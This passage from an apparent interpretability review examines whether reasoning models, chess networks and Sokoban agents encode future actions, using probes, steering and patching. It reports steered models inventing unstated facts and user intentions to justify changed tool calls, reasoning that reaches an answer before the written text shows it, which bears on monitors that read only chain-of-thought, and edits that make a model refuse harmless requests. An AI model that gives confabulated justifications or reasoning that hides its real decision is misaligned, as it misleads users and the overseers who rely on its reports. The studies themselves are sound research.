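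Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering reasoning models. They studied whether a model calls an outside tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. Their probes predicted this choice from the activations just before the first word of reasoning in two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

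About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the score fell, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time. But the prompt lists the available tools, and in some cases that list is empty or has nothing suitable, so an early probe could do well by detecting whether a suitable tool exists.

The steering direction was again the difference between two averages, one for runs that called a tool and one for runs that didn't. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, each based on 100 test cases.

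| Model | Benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Normally, the model's response was that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning was that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed a decision, so the effect didn't come from disruption in general.

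The models often invented reasons for the new decision. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on When2Call, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the changed decisions. They found that 53 of these relied on facts, default values or user intentions that were not in the prompt. The reasoning in changed cases was also 1.75 times as long on average.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice before they begin to deliberate. They did take their direction from the state before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. This changed the starting state and also gave the model a continuing input, so we can't tell from the flip rates which of the two mattered.

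Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations without adding anything. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer's token at four depths in the network. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and in up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the reasoning benchmark ProsQA. The output depends on this direction, but the model also needs it to write the answer's token, so removing it could block the answer at that last step without affecting any earlier decision.

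### The final answer or the next name?

Reasoning often mentions several candidates before settling on one. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. If that name is also the final answer, a probe that seems to read the final answer may instead be reading the next name.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two probes at the same position. They gave models synthetic puzzles, called DecisionDepth, in which one of several candidates was correct, and looked for runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. For example, if the right answer was Ada but the model named Ben first, then at the token before "Ben" one probe had to predict the next name, Ben, and the other had to predict the final answer, Ada. Both probes used the same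 simple design, and the researchers analysed only runs that ended in the correct answer.

The table gives the share of cases each probe got right. Chance accuracy is higher for the next name because the right answer is never among the options. The third row is for a public set of logic puzzles, where some of the positions came after the model had named the right answer.

| Model and task | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
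|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the DecisionDepth puzzles, so an observer who knew the solutions could almost always predict its final answer. But the activations contained little that the probe could use to identify that answer until the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. It was back down to 39% two tokens after the answer.

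A simple probe could have missed the final answer, so the researchers tested the probe by adding an artificial signal for that answer to the activations. The probe was right 97.5% of the time with a full-strength signal, 31.7% with a signal a tenth as strong, and 22.1% with no added signal. It could therefore detect an answer in the form they added, but the model might use a different form.

This finding doesn't hold for every model and task. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They used a different probe that could draw on all the earlier reasoning, and compared how well it predicted the next option letter and the final one wherever the two differed. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next letter beat its own by only 0.230.

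The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the first experiment. The reversal remains unexplained because some of the probes failed to train in the experiments meant to vary these factors one at a time.

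They also tried to test whether the decoded signals have any causal effect. They steered Qwen3.5-4B at the point where it gives its answer, where the answer should have been easiest to change, but none of the 400 answers changed. Because this basic check failed, they don't draw any conclusion from the steering about whether the signals have an effect.

An exploratory experiment by Han and colleagues worked better. They replaced the activations before one name with those from before another name in the same text. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as without the replacement (0.3%). As they point out, the effect on the next name is close to inevitable, because activations at that point must specify the next token. More interestingly, the model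 could apparently name the wrong candidate and still reach the same answer, perhaps because it could still attend to the puzzle and its earlier reasoning.

### When does the answer settle?

A different way to look for a decision is to stop the reasoning early and make the model answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. If p_i is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after i sentences, each sentence changes it by

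Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}

They call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Every text has one by definition, even if confidence grows slowly, so the size of the jump matters. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In most cases, one sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens on average, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. After that point, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but this had little effect on the answer they gave when stopped.

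Scalena and colleagues also corrupted the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the answer intact in 95% of runs, compared with 61% for numbers up to and including the boundary. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because when they corrupted the earlier text they also cut off everything after the boundary, which might have corrected the errors.

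The boundary is evidence against an early decision on these problems, since the sentences before it changed what the model would answer. However, the researchers selected for this by dropping every case where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is where it is most likely to have the answer from the start. The sudden jump may also just mark the sentence where the model finishes the calculation.

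*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included easier questions and compared probes, forced answers and a monitor given only the written reasoning, using GPT-OSS 120B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it saved at most 30%. The models changed course in their writing almost always in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so some of the visible doubt reflects a real change in the model.

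At the other extreme, models can't do some tasks without writing out the steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict final answers on 12 tasks. One task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching.

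The counting task shows why an outcome can be fixed long before it is readable. Halfway through, the tally so far and the remaining digits determine the answer, and the model has access to both. But nothing in the model needs to specify the answer until it has counted the rest. The model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is in a similar position, except that in the counting task a simple probe on one vector can't work out the answer early.

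These results suggest that whether an answer can be decoded early depends largely on whether the model can answer without reasoning. Answers to anachronism and recall questions are easy to decode early, whereas answers to logical deduction, DecisionDepth and counting problems are not. This would explain why Han and colleagues found opposite patterns on DecisionDepth and MMLU, although their experiments can't confirm it.

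Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the model's preference without a trained probe. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line reply with the verdict at the end. At each token they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability is for a set of phrases that would give that answer. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and never switched back before the verdict. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. The preference also settled early in some cases where the verdict was wrong.

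δ is closer to a decision than a probe score is, because it comes from the model's own output probabilities. A linear probe could recover δ well from the activations, but a probe trained on one wording of the task did worse on another, so the activations seem to encode the preference differently for different wordings. Steering changed δ but didn't reliably change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found what controls the answer.

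### Early answers that don't last

A model can have the right answer available at the start and lose it during the reasoning. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B on addition problems. Dalton interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy was often high at the start, fell sharply after the first steps and rose again near the end. The model counted as committed at a given point only if its answer was correct there and at every later point. Between 0% and 18.8% of runs met this standard halfway through the reasoning, depending on the training stage and the number of digits.

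The information may still have been there when accuracy fell, because a model interrupted in the middle of a sum may give the partial result it has just written. But reasoning can override an answer the model could have given. On ten problems, the model answered correctly when asked directly, but then received a complete chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The version from the earliest of the three training stages repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the fully trained version did so seven times.

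Dalton concludes that an answer can be decodable early even if the model doesn't currently prefer it or further computation will change it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) draws a similar distinction within a single pass through the network, where the middle layers can contain a decodable answer that the model doesn't select.

Dalton also looked for carries, the digits that move to the next column in addition. From the end of the prompt, probes could predict whether a column would receive a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, against a baseline of 57%. Steering along the probe's direction did not change the answer the way a different carry would. Patching in a short stretch of activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the full answer expected from the swap. The model may store carries in a more complicated form, or the probes may have found a signal that the model doesn't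 use.

A small experiment by Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, suggests that an early answer can be wrong and later corrected. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in most runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle answered "walk" just before the model committed to an answer in writing. The oracle usually answered "drive" on activations from unrelated text, so a general preference for "walk" doesn't explain this. Six runs give only a hint that the model began with the obvious answer, "walk", and later overrode it.

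### Detecting a behaviour and predicting one

The same questions arise for broader behaviours, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) first ran each prompt ten times through four reasoning models, with random sampling, to see how often the outcome varied. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome.

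For these prompts, the state at the end of the prompt can't contain a final decision, because the outcome also depends on which words the software samples. In one example, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance with the request, compared with 40% for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to". The researchers suggest that when all ten runs agree, the model has effectively decided before reasoning. But agreement alone is weak evidence of that, because any system that reliably follows the same path from the same start would also give the same result each time.

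They estimated how likely a behaviour was after each sentence by completing the response ten more times from that point. Then they trained linear probes to predict this probability from the activations at the end of the sentence. The probes were right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not.

Kortukov and colleagues compared their probes for predicting future behaviour with probes of the same kind trained only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared in the text. The probes trained on final answers worked well there but predicted future behaviour poorly, especially early in the reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have separate features for detecting a behaviour in existing text and for predicting it. This matters for steering because steering directions are often derived from text that already shows the behaviour.

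The result is a good reason not to treat a detector's output as a sign of intention. It is weaker evidence that the model has two separate sets of features. Like Dong and colleagues' probes, the detection probes were not trained on activations from the middle of the reasoning, so they might fail there only because those activations differ from the ones used in training.

Kortukov and colleagues also used the predictions to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several possible next sentences. They scored each one with a slightly more flexible version of the probe and kept the one that made the target behaviour most or least likely. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model normally preferred short-term rewards in 46% of cases, and this method reduced the rate to 5% or raised it to 89%. It also damaged the writing less than adding a direction to the activations did.

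This shows that the probe's predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but not that the model uses the signal, because the researchers left the activations alone and changed only the text, by choosing among sentences the model had written.

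## Do game-playing networks store future moves?

Moves in a game are discrete, so a probe has a definite target. Researchers can edit the signal for one move and check whether that move changes. In chess puzzles, they also know the best line of play, so they can tell when a network goes wrong. Some game-playing agents are recurrent, and their state evolves between moves under a fixed rule, much as in the models of motor cortex. For these agents, the initial-condition reading is a serious alternative.

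A stored plan should differ from the oscillator's starting state in ways that experiments can detect. That state is only two numbers, and both affect almost every later output. In a plan, separate parts of the signal should correspond to separate moves and places. Other computation in the network should read and revise those parts, for example when a route turns out to be blocked. Editing one part should change the matching move.

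### Later moves in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess engine. The full engine searches through many possible continuations, but the paper examines only its policy network, which takes one board position and outputs a probability for each legal move. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square). The researchers guessed that the network might keep information about later moves on those moves' squares too.

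Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

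For activation patching, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. Then they copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55. In the last few layers, the first move's target square mattered most, so the information seems to move there from the third move's target, as the rhyme moved between positions in Gemma-3-27B.

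An attention head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, carries some of the information about future moves. In many puzzles, this head attends from the first move's target square to the third's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the paths that a knight, bishop or rook could take. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from reading that move's target square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for the wrong pieces had little effect. The network apparently works out what a piece could do from a square the piece hasn't reached yet.

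Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square t₃ from the vectors h at each square y and at the first move's target t₁:

P(t₃ = y) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c)

U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned offset. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. But an untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, and a good chess player could find the third move from the board alone, so the patching and attention results are better evidence than the probe's score.

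The version of Leela in this study takes only the current board as input and keeps nothing from one move to the next. The signal on h4 therefore can't directly cause the rook move. It can only help the network choose the knight move that makes the rook move possible. In the terms used for language models, this would be backward planning without forward planning. The initial-condition reading is also hard to apply, because the state that contained the signal no longer exists when the network chooses the rook move.

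But the signal might describe the present rather than the future. The vector at h4 could encode that a rook there would attack the king, which could make the knight sacrifice more attractive without specifying that White will play the rook move. Cruz (2025) acknowledges in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that experiments of this kind can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

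### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz extended the patching and probing to the fifth and seventh moves. Both had some effect on the choice of the first move, although probes decoded the seventh with low accuracy. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When three moves all went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. This matters for Jenner and colleagues' averages because their filtering favoured sacrifices. The first two moves shared a target square in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

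Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect. The network may not use those signals, or it may use them in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't reveal.

The most informative of Cruz's tests used 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about evenly between two lines of play. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. We would expect this if each later move supports the first move of its own line. However, the patch only damages the signal for a later move. A stronger test would replace that signal with one for a different later move and check whether Leela plays a first move that prepares for it.

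Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more precise edit to a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They decomposed its attention and MLP layers into features and found that the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average. In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A feature that marks squares defended by the opponent's rook was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the network's probability of playing the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

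So the network stores this information by square, later computation uses it, and changing it on one square affects the move to that square. But the feature describes the current board, and the affected move is the next one. The experiment is good evidence that the network's signals are organised by square, but not direct evidence that it stores later moves.

### When the network doesn't play the line it found

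Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at a middle layer of Leela but the network plays another. They identified these "forgotten puzzles" by applying the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would choose at that point. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

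The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the same weight in L12H12 still lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes read the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

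In the solved puzzles, the network's choice is the best line, so a probe trained to decode one is also trained to decode the other. In the forgotten puzzles, the two differ, and the probes still decode the best line. They can't be decoding what the network will do, because it doesn't play the first move of that line. The decoded signal therefore seems to represent a possible continuation that the network has found but not necessarily chosen.

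Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the last layers, which increasingly favour cautious play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces them with a quiet move. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

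The quiet move is a mistake by an independent standard. When the researchers ran these positions through the search that produces Leela's training data, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. A mismatch between Leela's output and the signal can therefore be an error, which is never true of the oscillator. The forgotten puzzles also show that an accurate account of a network's look-ahead may not predict its move.

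### A map of moves in Sokoban

The chess network can't carry a plan from one move to the next, but some agents that play Sokoban can. In this puzzle, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent called a DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how its actions change the board. Its state has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 grid. Before each move, the network performs three updates of the whole state, called ticks, using the same weights each time. It carries the result over to the next move.

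The researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each linear probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for a square, and predicted up, down, left, right or never for that square. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the game. The probe did far better than one given the contents of that square on the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the board probe a lot but hardly helped the probe of the agent's state, so the state keeps most of the information about a square's future at that square.

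The network's design partly accounts for this arrangement. A DRC is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights around every square, so its state lines up with the board from the start. But the agent had to learn to encode future pushes in the numbers at those squares.

The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one game, the decoded route for a box was impossible, and a longer route replaced it before the agent got there. In another, a box's route switched to a different target.

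They also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions improved over those ticks. The agent hadn't moved, so the improvement came from the network's own computation and not from the predicted moves getting closer. This alone doesn't establish planning, because any system settling into a stable state may become easier to read. Stronger evidence is that, at about the stage of training when the probes started to work well, the agent also started to solve extra puzzles when given time to think.

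Routes also develop between moves in other recurrent agents. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied the same kind of probe to two Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. The four-layer agent's decoded route was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well. They didn't edit the routes, so their result concerns only how the signal develops.

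### Editing a route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded route by editing it. To write an answer into a square, they added the probe's weight vector for that answer, w, to the state g at that square:

g′ = g + w

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction of movement to one square at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table compares these edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

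| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Random vectors | Box rerouted | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success with random vectors varied a lot from one set to another, so those percentages are imprecise, but most of the differences are large.

The researchers did not edit the rest of the long route. The network filled it in, and in their examples the route decoded after the edit went the long way round. So the edit did more than force a single action. The network seems to have treated "never" on a square much as it would treat an obstacle there, and to have computed a new route that still reached the target. Ward requires this kind of flexibility of a directive representation.

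The "never" edit was repeated at every step, so it acted as a continuing input, like the steering of reasoning models. The result therefore doesn't show how long a single change to the state would last.

Finding signals like these appears easier than editing them successfully. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The teams recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They did better on probing than on interventions, and they missed that routes grow from both ends.

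### How the network extends and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read another DRC agent's routes without a probe. Each layer of the agent has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. They classified 59 of the agent's 96 channels as path channels, most of which correspond to movement in a particular direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box is there.

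To test whether the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Some channels also encode order. Suppose two boxes will pass through the same square, the first going down and the second going right. The direction for the second box stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term channel that affects the agent's next actions. This lets the agent store both directions for the same square separately.

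The network builds routes with its convolutional weights, known as kernels. In simplified form, with x increasing to the right, a "right" channel R changes at each update roughly as follows:

R_new(x, y) = R(x, y) + a R(x − 1, y) + b R(x + 1, y)

The constants a and b are positive. Pushing a box right from x − 1 moves it to x, where another push right would continue the route. The a term adds that push and extends the route forwards. The b term extends the route backwards, because a push right from x brings a box to x + 1. Other kernels add turns by linking channels for different directions. Their weights are smaller, so routes go straight where possible.

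Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along any route that leads to an obstacle, erasing the route's last steps so that another route can replace it. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the competing directions, in a level built with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

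They also edited the channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing along a probe's directions. Editing the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They think the probes did worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. This test covers only the next action, whereas Bush and colleagues' edits changed whole routes.

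The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation. But the researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other separately trained agents. They also tested the original agent on a larger board. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and a larger one would require longer routes than any it had learned to maintain. Using this account, the researchers made the route-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, which enabled the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level.

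### Can a map of moves also be a starting state?

The Sokoban agent is a recurrent dynamical system. Like the oscillator's state, its state at any moment is an initial condition for everything it does afterwards. Someone who knew all the weights could predict its moves from that state without mentioning routes.

Unlike the oscillator, the Sokoban agent has an entry for a push that may be many moves away, and the network works on that entry before the push happens. No part of the oscillator's state corresponds to its output at step 90, which the system reaches only by passing through the earlier outputs. The Sokoban network adds the push that should come next, checks the result against the walls and deletes the entry if the route fails. These operations make sense as a way of solving the puzzle only if the entry stands for a push from that square. Describing them as numbers changing under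 a rule is equally correct but explains much less.

The deleted entries are especially good evidence that the network represents future moves. Each one specified a push that the agent never made, and the network removed it because the push would not have worked. An initial condition cannot be wrong about the future in this way, because it leads to whatever happens next.

A defender of the initial-condition reading could accurately describe all this as a system settling into one of several attractors, with the deleted routes as passing disturbances. But the attractors correspond to routes, and the researchers could redirect a box because they knew which entry corresponds to which push. Anyone using the dynamical description would need the same map to predict the effect of an edit on a square nobody had tried.

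It is less clear exactly what each entry represents about the future. It could be a forecast that the agent will push a box right from a particular square, or a conditional instruction to do so if a box gets there. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the channels to a value function, which scores how good an action would be in a given situation. But the agent's entries mostly form a single connected route, which scores alone would not need to do. Under all three interpretations, each entry is about a particular push at a particular place, so the representational reading doesn't depend on which one is right.

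## Which experiments can tell the two readings apart?

In Sokoban, researchers could edit an entry for a push and watch the route change. With a language model or a monkey's cortex, they often know only that a signal predicts an action, and they still have to find out whether it represents the action or just starts the process that produces it.

More recordings of normal behaviour are unlikely to tell the two readings apart. *Learning Neural Evolution Operators* (Hakkak Moghadam Torbati, 2026), a review of models of brain activity, argues that such recordings usually fit many different rules for how a system changes over time, so researchers have to disturb the system to narrow the rules down. The review also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understood. They found convincing statistical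 patterns but couldn't recover how the chip organises its computation.

### Two systems with the same output

System A stores the number −1 and outputs it when a cue arrives. System B is the two-unit oscillator, which starts at (3, 1) and turns 1 degree per step. It outputs the value of unit 1 when the cue arrives. If the cue comes at step 90, B also outputs −1.

Both systems allow perfect probes. In A, the probe gives the stored number a weight of 1, and in B, it gives the two starting values weights of 0 and −1. Each probe stays perfect if we change the stored number in A or the starting state in B.

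Now suppose B rotates at half the speed. By step 90 it has turned only 45 degrees, so its output is

x₁ = cos(45°) × 3 − sin(45°) × 1 ≈ 1.41

A has no rotation to slow down, so it still outputs −1. The original probes predict −1 for both systems, which is now wrong for B. Seeing this difference requires keeping the original probes, because a new probe trained at the new speed would have weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and would again be perfect.

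| Change | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half-speed rotation | −1 | 1.41 |
| Cue at step 180 | −1 | −3 |
| Half-speed rotation and cue at step 180 | −1 | −1 |
| Add 1 to A's stored number or to unit 2's starting value in B | 0 | −2 |

B outputs −1 again if the cue slows down along with the rotation. Something similar may happen in brains. Hakkak Moghadam Torbati's review cites work by Beiran and colleagues on recurrent networks in which a steady input changed how fast the state moved along its path without changing the path. Recordings from frontal cortex showed signs of the same pattern. If the process that triggers an action slows down along with the state, a starting state can still predict the action at any speed.

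### What best explains the signal?

If a signal represents an action, it should be similar whenever the action is the same, even if the activity in between differs. If it is a starting state, it should follow the later activity more closely than it follows the action, as preparatory activity in monkey motor cortex did. If we start B from many random states, its output at step 90 explains all the variation in unit 2's starting value and none in unit 1's. The activity of both units at any later step explains both starting values completely.

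This comparison can favour the wrong reading if the researchers haven't thought of the action variable that the signal represents, or if the later activity also represents the action. For example, if a language model plans "night" at the line break, its activations near the end of the line will probably also represent "night", so they would explain the signal very well even though the signal is a plan. A fair test needs cases in which the action and the later activity vary independently, such as second lines that end in the same word after very different text.

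### Is one change enough?

Both readings predict that changing the signal once can change the action, and this works in both A and B. A single change can therefore rule out the possibility that the signal is unused, but it can't decide between the two readings. It also avoids a problem with much of the steering in studies of reasoning, where researchers kept intervening on the model while it wrote.

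The side effects of an edit are more informative. Changing A's stored number affects only the cued output. Changing unit 2's starting value in B from 1 to −2 raises the output at step 90 from −1 to 2, but it also changes unit 1 at almost all the other steps. If a researcher edits a model's signal for the last word of a line and everything from the next word onwards changes in unrelated ways, the signal looks more like B's state than A's stored number.

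In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found two "basins", regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby activations. Activations from refusals fell into one basin and those from compliant responses into the other. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

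A failed edit is harder to interpret because, even if the model has no backup elsewhere, its layers may have returned the activation to where it started. In a transformer, even a successful single edit has a lasting effect, because the edited token's keys and values stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them.

### Different routes to the same action

System A holds −1 whether the cue comes at step 90 or step 180. To output −1, System B needs unit 2 to start at 1 if the cue comes at step 90, and unit 1 to start at 1 if it comes at step 180. The other unit can start anywhere. So the starting state B needs for the same output depends on when the output comes.

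In couplets, researchers could train a probe for "night" on short second lines and test it on long ones. A signal that specifies the word should be much the same in both. If the signal is part of a starting state that produces the word only after a certain sequence of steps, the probe should do worse on the long lines.

The result depends on which routes the researchers vary. The starting states (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (50, 1) take B through very different values, but all lead to −1 at step 90. Someone who always gave the cue at step 90 would find that unit 2 started at 1 every time and might conclude that it represents the output. Similarly, in Kao and colleagues' model of motor cortex, the starting states that produce a given reach need to agree only along the few directions that affect the reach. A negative result can also mislead, because a system may represent the same action in different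 ways in different situations.

### A change of dynamics

B's wrong output at half speed seems to show that its starting state never represented −1. But someone could reply that the rotation turns B's state into an output, so if anything in B reads the state, the rotation does, and slowing it changes the reader. We can also change A's reader by replacing its output device with one that reverses the sign. A then outputs 1, but few people would conclude that it had never stored −1.

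Changing the reader may change what the signal stands for. In Bechtel's account, representation depends partly on the process that uses the signal, so one could argue that B's state stands for 1.41 at half speed and isn't wrong. In Millikan's account, content depends on a history of use. A brief laboratory change doesn't alter that history, so the new output would fail to carry out the old instruction.

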